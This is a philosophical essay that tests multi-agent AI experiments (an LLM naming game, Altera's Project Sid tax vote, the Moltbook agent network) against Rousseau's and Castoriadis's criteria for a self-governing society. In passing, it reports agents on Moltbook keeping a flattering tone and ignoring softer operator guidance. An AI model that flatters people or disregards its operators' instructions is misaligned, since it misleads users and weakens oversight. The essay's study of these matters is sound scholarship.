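Castoriadis thought that every society makes its own institutions, including societies that would deny it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cornelius Castoriadis (1922—1997)*, he called a society heteronomous if it can't question its norms, or believes that they come from God, nature, history or its ancestors. *Confronting Heteronomy* emphasises that such a society created its own heteronomy and hides this from itself. A society that makes its own rules is therefore autonomous only if its members also know that they made the rules and can ask whether the rules are good. Castoriadis believed that institutions of this kind had appeared only twice, in Athens in the fifth century BCE and in Western Europe during the Enlightenment. Both cases were incomplete. Athens, for example, excluded women.

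Rousseau and Castoriadis together suggest three tests for a society's norm autonomy:

1. Do the members make the rule?
2. Can they change the procedure for changing it?
3. Do they know that the rule is theirs?

The second test comes from Rousseau's claim that no fundamental law can bind the people as a whole, not even the social contract.

The fishing cooperative could fail any of these tests. If the harbour authority imposes the Sunday ban, the cooperative fails the first. If the members vote on the ban but the authority decides who has a vote, it fails the second, and the authority can get a different law by choosing different voters. Suppose instead that the members' great-grandparents agreed on the ban, and everyone now thinks the sea punishes people who fish on Sundays. The cooperative then fails the third, even though the ban exists only because its members keep observing it.

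A society can pass the second test and still make some rules hard to change. Castoriadis described autonomy as self-limitation. For example, the cooperative might decide that any change to its voting rules needs three-quarters of the votes. The cooperative would fail the test only if someone else had set that threshold or the members had no way to lower it.

None of the tests measures whether a rule is good. An autonomous society can make terrible laws, and Castoriadis accepted that what societies create can be extremely good or extremely bad. Jürgen Habermas questioned whether Castoriadis had any basis for preferring one society's institutions to another's. Castoriadis conceded that nobody can prove the value of autonomy, because any attempt to prove something presupposes the freedom to question it.

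### A convention that nobody chose

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether a group of language models would settle on a shared rule if nobody proposed one. The journal version appeared in *Science Advances* in 2025. They used a "naming game", which repeats four steps:

1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a "name" from the same list of letters, which the program shuffles every time.
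3. If the two choices match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent's memory keeps the choices and points from its last five interactions.

The prompt doesn't mention a group, and the agents gain points only for matching their current partner. The model's task is to predict a player's next choice rather than to play directly, and the program treats the prediction as the move.

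In groups of 24 agents with ten letters to choose from, matches were rare at first and several letters were about equally popular. Then one letter spread until every agent used it. This happened with all four models in the study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3 reached a convention by round 15, while Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents and groups choosing from all 26 letters also reached a convention.

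Some letters became the convention more often than others. When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, nearly all chose A first, so A became the convention. But a group could also favour a letter that its members didn't favour at the start. In one test, agents based on Llama 3.1 chose between Q and M. Without any memory, an agent chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance, yet the groups settled on M more often than Q.

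The agents began to prefer M once they had a history. After a match, an agent nearly always repeated its letter, and after one failure it nearly always switched. After two failures, however, agents favored M. An agent that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. By their third interaction, agents were choosing M about 56% of the time. From then on, M was more likely to produce a match, which led agents to repeat it.

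Ashery and colleagues conclude that testing agents one at a time can miss a bias that the group will have, which is true if the tester only looks at agents without a history. But the figures of 85% and 45% measure what a single agent does with a particular memory, so a tester could have found the bias by giving one agent invented memories. The tendency presumably comes from the model's training. If so, the model's developer unintentionally influenced which rule the group would adopt, without taking part in the game.

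Once a group had a convention, it kept it indefinitely, except that some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the letter they tended to avoid. The researchers then added committed agents that always chose the other letter. With enough of them, the whole group switched. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. The 2% comes from groups of 48, where it is a single agent. In an earlier experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

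The agents make the rule only in the way that walkers make a path across a field, since none of them proposes it or decides on it. Castoriadis's account allows for such rules, because he thought that language and customs develop mostly outside legislation and that everybody is potentially their coauthor. But people can also talk about their language. If the fishers realise that their word for newcomers is insulting, they can agree to drop it. The agents in the naming game can only name a letter, so they can't discuss the rule.

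They clearly fail the other two tests. The list of letters, the points and the pairing are fixed, and an agent that doesn't know it belongs to a group can't know the group has a rule.

The outcome was also hard to predict, but that alone doesn't make the convention the group's own creation in Castoriadis's sense. For him, creation produces something that the earlier conditions don't account for, while an unpredictable event can still follow entirely from conditions that nobody fully knows. The winning letter was on the researchers' list from the beginning, so the group didn't invent it.

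The game's only aim is to match other agents, so an agent that switches to the minority's letter is acting sensibly, whereas a model that gives up a correct answer under group pressure shows poor judgement. Still, whoever installs the committed agents can choose the group's new rule, even if every other agent responds sensibly to its own experience.

The first and third tests would be more interesting if the researchers told the agents about the group, showed them which letters its members were using, and let each pair exchange a few sentences before choosing. If the agents then moved from M to Q because one of them had pointed out that M looks too much like N, and could later explain why they had moved, they would have decided on a rule and would know that it was theirs.

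### A vote on taxes

In *Project Sid* (2024), an early experiment by Altera, agents voted on a written law. They lived in the video game Minecraft and relied largely on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each run had 25 voters with occupations such as builder or miner, three campaigners, and an election manager that stayed in a remote location. The constitution required voters to put 20% of their possessions in a community chest whenever taxes were due. In each run, the campaigners argued either all for higher taxes or all for lower ones.

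A run lasted 20 minutes, with five tax collections in each half. The vote took place during the first half:

- Minute 5: The voters and campaigners comment on the constitution.
- Minute 6: The election manager turns their comments into amendments.
- Minute 7: The voters answer yes, no or abstain on each amendment.
- Minute 8: The election manager has counted the votes and updated the constitution.
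- Minute 10: All the agents receive the new version.

Altera also ran the experiment with a constitution that stayed the same whatever the agents said about it, and with simpler agents that lacked the software modules for social awareness, goals and keeping track of their surroundings. It ran each combination of version and campaign four times.

| Version | Payments after minute 10, low-tax campaign | Payments after minute 10, high-tax campaign |
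|---|---|---|
| Full agents, constitution they could amend | Fell | Rose |
| Full agents, frozen constitution | Stayed about the same | Stayed about the same |
| Simpler agents, constitution they could amend | Rose | Rose |

Before the vote, the full agents paid about 20% on average, as the law required. In one run with a low-tax campaign, the voters reduced the rate to between 5% and 10%, and average payments fell to 9%. There were no police, so the agents weren't paying out of fear of punishment. They may have been following an instruction, as language models usually do, so the payments alone can't show whether they accepted the law.

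In the frozen version, the campaigners were just as active, but payments hardly changed. So the campaign seems to have affected what the agents paid mainly by changing the law, and didn't lead them to ignore a law that was still in force. The agents behaved like a person who thinks a tax is too high but pays it until parliament lowers it.

The voters partly pass the first test, because their comments and votes changed the law. But the experimenters greatly influenced its content. They had told one low-tax campaigner that the rate should be around 5–10%, the range the voters adopted in the run just described. They had told a high-tax campaigner that it should be at least 25%. Altera reports no runs without campaigners, or with campaigners on both sides, so the results don't show what the 25 voters would have decided by themselves.

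A vote can be autonomous even when people campaign to influence it. If a persuasive priest talked the fishers into their Sunday ban, the ban would still be theirs. The priest would live under the ban too, other fishers could argue with him, and he might change his mind. Altera's campaigners, by contrast, all promoted the same side throughout the run because people outside the society had told them to. In this they were like the committed agents in the naming game, except that they used arguments.

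The election manager had power too, because it wrote the amendments. Suppose most voters would like a 15% tax, but the only proposed amendment sets it at 8%. They have to choose between 8% and the existing 20%, and a majority for either would be weak evidence of what they wanted.

The society fails the second test. The agents could change the text of the constitution, but the timetable and the election manager's job were part of the experimenters' program. If the voters had passed an amendment abolishing the election manager, the text would have changed, but the program would still have sent the manager the votes. *Project Sid* acknowledges this limit and describes starting from existing laws as a step towards agents that develop their own.

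It also says that the agents can't show how democracy arises from nothing, because their models learned from human writing. This is a fair point about the origin of institutions, but it isn't a reason to deny the agents autonomy. The citizens of Athens didn't start from nothing either, and Castoriadis thought that even the most radical revolution has to work with what it inherits.

The third test is harder to apply. The prompts described each agent as a citizen and a voter, showed it the current law and asked what should change, so the agents had the information they needed to see the law as theirs. The experimenters could have checked whether they did by asking them at the end why the tax had changed. But an agent that answered "because we decided to lower it" would be only partly right, because the rule had largely come from outside. These voters could therefore make the opposite mistake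 to Castoriadis's heteronomous societies, which make their own rules but credit somebody else.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Like Reddit, it has posts, comments, votes and topic communities. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that Moltbook's homepage listed more than 2.8 million agents, 17,900 communities, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments that February. Most of these agents also had other work, for example as personal assistants or programmers. Moltbook might seem a better place to look for a society that governs itself, because no experimenter assigned the agents roles or planted campaigners among them.

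Researchers disagree about how much people were involved in Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the platform as a society of agents in which no human users take part. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that anyone with an API key, a kind of password for programs, could post on behalf of any registered agent. Newspapers around the world had taken some of the platform's most famous posts as signs that AI was becoming conscious. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of these posts either traced back to human marketing accounts or had never existed on the platform.

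Posts that an agent really wrote can also reflect its operator's wishes. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that the text files an operator uses to set up an agent determine what it believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up. Some operators are precise and others leave the agent a lot of freedom, but any operator can write a belief straight into the files, whereas Castelfranchi's conditions would require the operator to convince the agent of it.

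*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes a file that tells an agent it has "FULL autonomy" on Moltbook. The file also tells it to choose its own topics, act on its own judgement and start conversations, because engaging is better than staying silent. An agent that posts a lot after reading this is following instructions, so its goal of being active comes from whoever wrote the file. It still has more freedom than an agent that must post a given text, because it can decide what to say.

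Another file in the same study forbids the agent from keeping any memory between sessions. If a group of such agents voted for a rule on Monday, none of them would remember it on Tuesday. They could pass the third test only with a written record, and they would have to trust that nobody had altered it.

*Form Without Function* (2026) examined how agents on the platform responded to changes in their instructions. Strict limits changed the agents' behaviour overnight, but they mostly ignored softer guidance. The amount of posting, commenting, spam and upvoting depended on the instructions. The agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same, so the study attributes these to the underlying models. Much of what looks like the society's own character therefore comes from the people who write the instructions or train the models.

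An agent that ignores the softer guidance has not necessarily rejected a norm, because it may never have recognised the guidance as one.

The same study found that agents hardly ever argued, seldom responded to each other in kind and cast votes that carried little information. Such behaviour is a poor basis for making laws together. If members upvote nearly everything, a majority in favour of a rule is almost no evidence that they want it.

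### A society of operators

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, list four properties that a group of agents needs to count as a society: objectives (the agents' own or their users'), shared rules, autonomy, and enough members in lasting contact to produce patterns that no one member's behavior explains. They think no existing group fully has all four. Moltbook has enough members, but its public posts don't show how much the agents decide for themselves.

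Autonomy in their sense allows a user to set the goal, as long as the agent is the main decision-maker. Their example of a group without it is the set of trading programs on a stock exchange. These interact in large numbers, under strict rules, and each tries to make a profit for its firm. But they only execute strategies that people have programmed, so Lee and colleagues say that they form a society of the firms. The argument runs:

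1. The patterns in a society come from its members' decisions.
2. The programs decide nothing for themselves, because their firms chose their strategies.
3. Therefore, if the patterns on the exchange belong to any society, it is the society of the firms.

Rousseau made a similar distinction. He wrote that if one man enslaves others, however many, the result is a master and his slaves, not a people, and that nothing holds the slaves together after he dies.

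The argument is right that the firms can change how trading works and their programs can't. If trading becomes too fast, for example, the firms can agree to slow it down. But this doesn't mean the firms control the patterns. Samuel couldn't foresee what his own checkers program would learn, and a hundred firms that each know their own strategy may not foresee the combined effect of all the strategies. Prices could then fall suddenly without the firms or their programs having decided it.

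Operators can also fail the three tests. If Moltbook's owner alone writes the platform's rules, the people who run agents there have no more say in those rules than their agents do. These operators would then be a society governed by rules someone else made, with their agents carrying messages for them.

Lee and colleagues require a society to have some rules, such as a penalty for manipulation, but the platform can impose them. A group could therefore count as a society in their sense and fail all three of the tests from Rousseau and Castoriadis.

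### Can one be autonomous without the other?

A society can lack norm autonomy even if its agents have it. For example, if every buyer in a marketplace judged rules as Ana's program does, the operator would still make all the rules, so the marketplace would fail the first test.

Castoriadis would consider the buyers' own autonomy incomplete too. A person can decide many things for herself, but she also lives under laws that apply to everyone, and she can call those laws hers only if she could have helped to make them. He said that anyone who wants to be free but takes no interest in society's institutions should go back to grammar school. His argument seems right about shared laws, but the buyers could still be autonomous about everything else.

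Castoriadis wrote that an autonomous society "can only be composed of autonomous individuals." An extreme case supports him. If all 25 voters in a society perfectly imitated one large company, the company would decide every vote and so make every law.

But the company can usually get its way with far fewer than 25 votes. Suppose it controls nine, and the other 16 voters are fully autonomous, decide independently and are as likely to vote for a law as against it. The company then needs only four of the 16 for a majority of 13, and it has about a 99% chance of getting them. With three votes instead of nine, it would still get its way about 74% of the time. An outsider can therefore decide a society's laws even when most of its members are autonomous.

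The result also depends on who controls the members. Suppose each of the 25 voters follows orders from a different village. None of the voters is autonomous, yet no single outsider decides the outcome, and the villages may be governing themselves through their delegates. This is a society of operators in Lee and colleagues' sense, and it could pass all three tests. The autonomous society is then the federation of villages, and the delegates are only its means of voting. Castoriadis's principle therefore still holds, provided that the villages are counted as the members.

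It is still too strict if it means that every member must be autonomous. A fishing cooperative can be autonomous even if a few members always vote as their fathers did, as long as enough others could notice a bad rule and object, and the procedure allows their objections to affect the outcome. Castoriadis saw the beginnings of autonomy in Athens, which gave women no part in making its laws, so he must have thought that a society could be autonomous to a degree.

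Castoriadis pointed out that his principle leads to a circle, because a free society needs free individuals, but people become free by growing up in a free society. Rousseau had seen that the circle can also keep people unfree, when he wrote that slaves lose even the desire to escape. Castoriadis replied that several societies had broken out of it by changing their institutions and their members at the same time. He thought the best safeguard afterwards was education that produces citizens who understand why laws are necessary and can still question them.

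The designer of a group of artificial agents could both train them to question rules and give them a first procedure for making rules. Their habit of questioning would then come from the designer, much as a daughter's honesty may come from her parents. The habit could still count as the agents' own if they can also question the designer's choices, including that procedure.

Altera's experiment could be adapted to test this. The experimenters would leave out the campaigners, write the voting procedure into the constitution and have the program carry out whatever the constitution says, so that an amendment abolishing the election manager would take effect. They would then start groups with different procedures, such as majority rule, unanimity or a single ruler. If every group kept the procedure it was given, the experimenters would in effect have chosen it. If the groups under a single ruler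 regularly replaced him, and the groups with a fairer procedure examined it and kept it, that would be some evidence that the agents were judging the procedures for themselves. If all the groups ended up with majority rule, the evidence would be weaker, because their shared model could have picked up that habit in training, like the preference for M.
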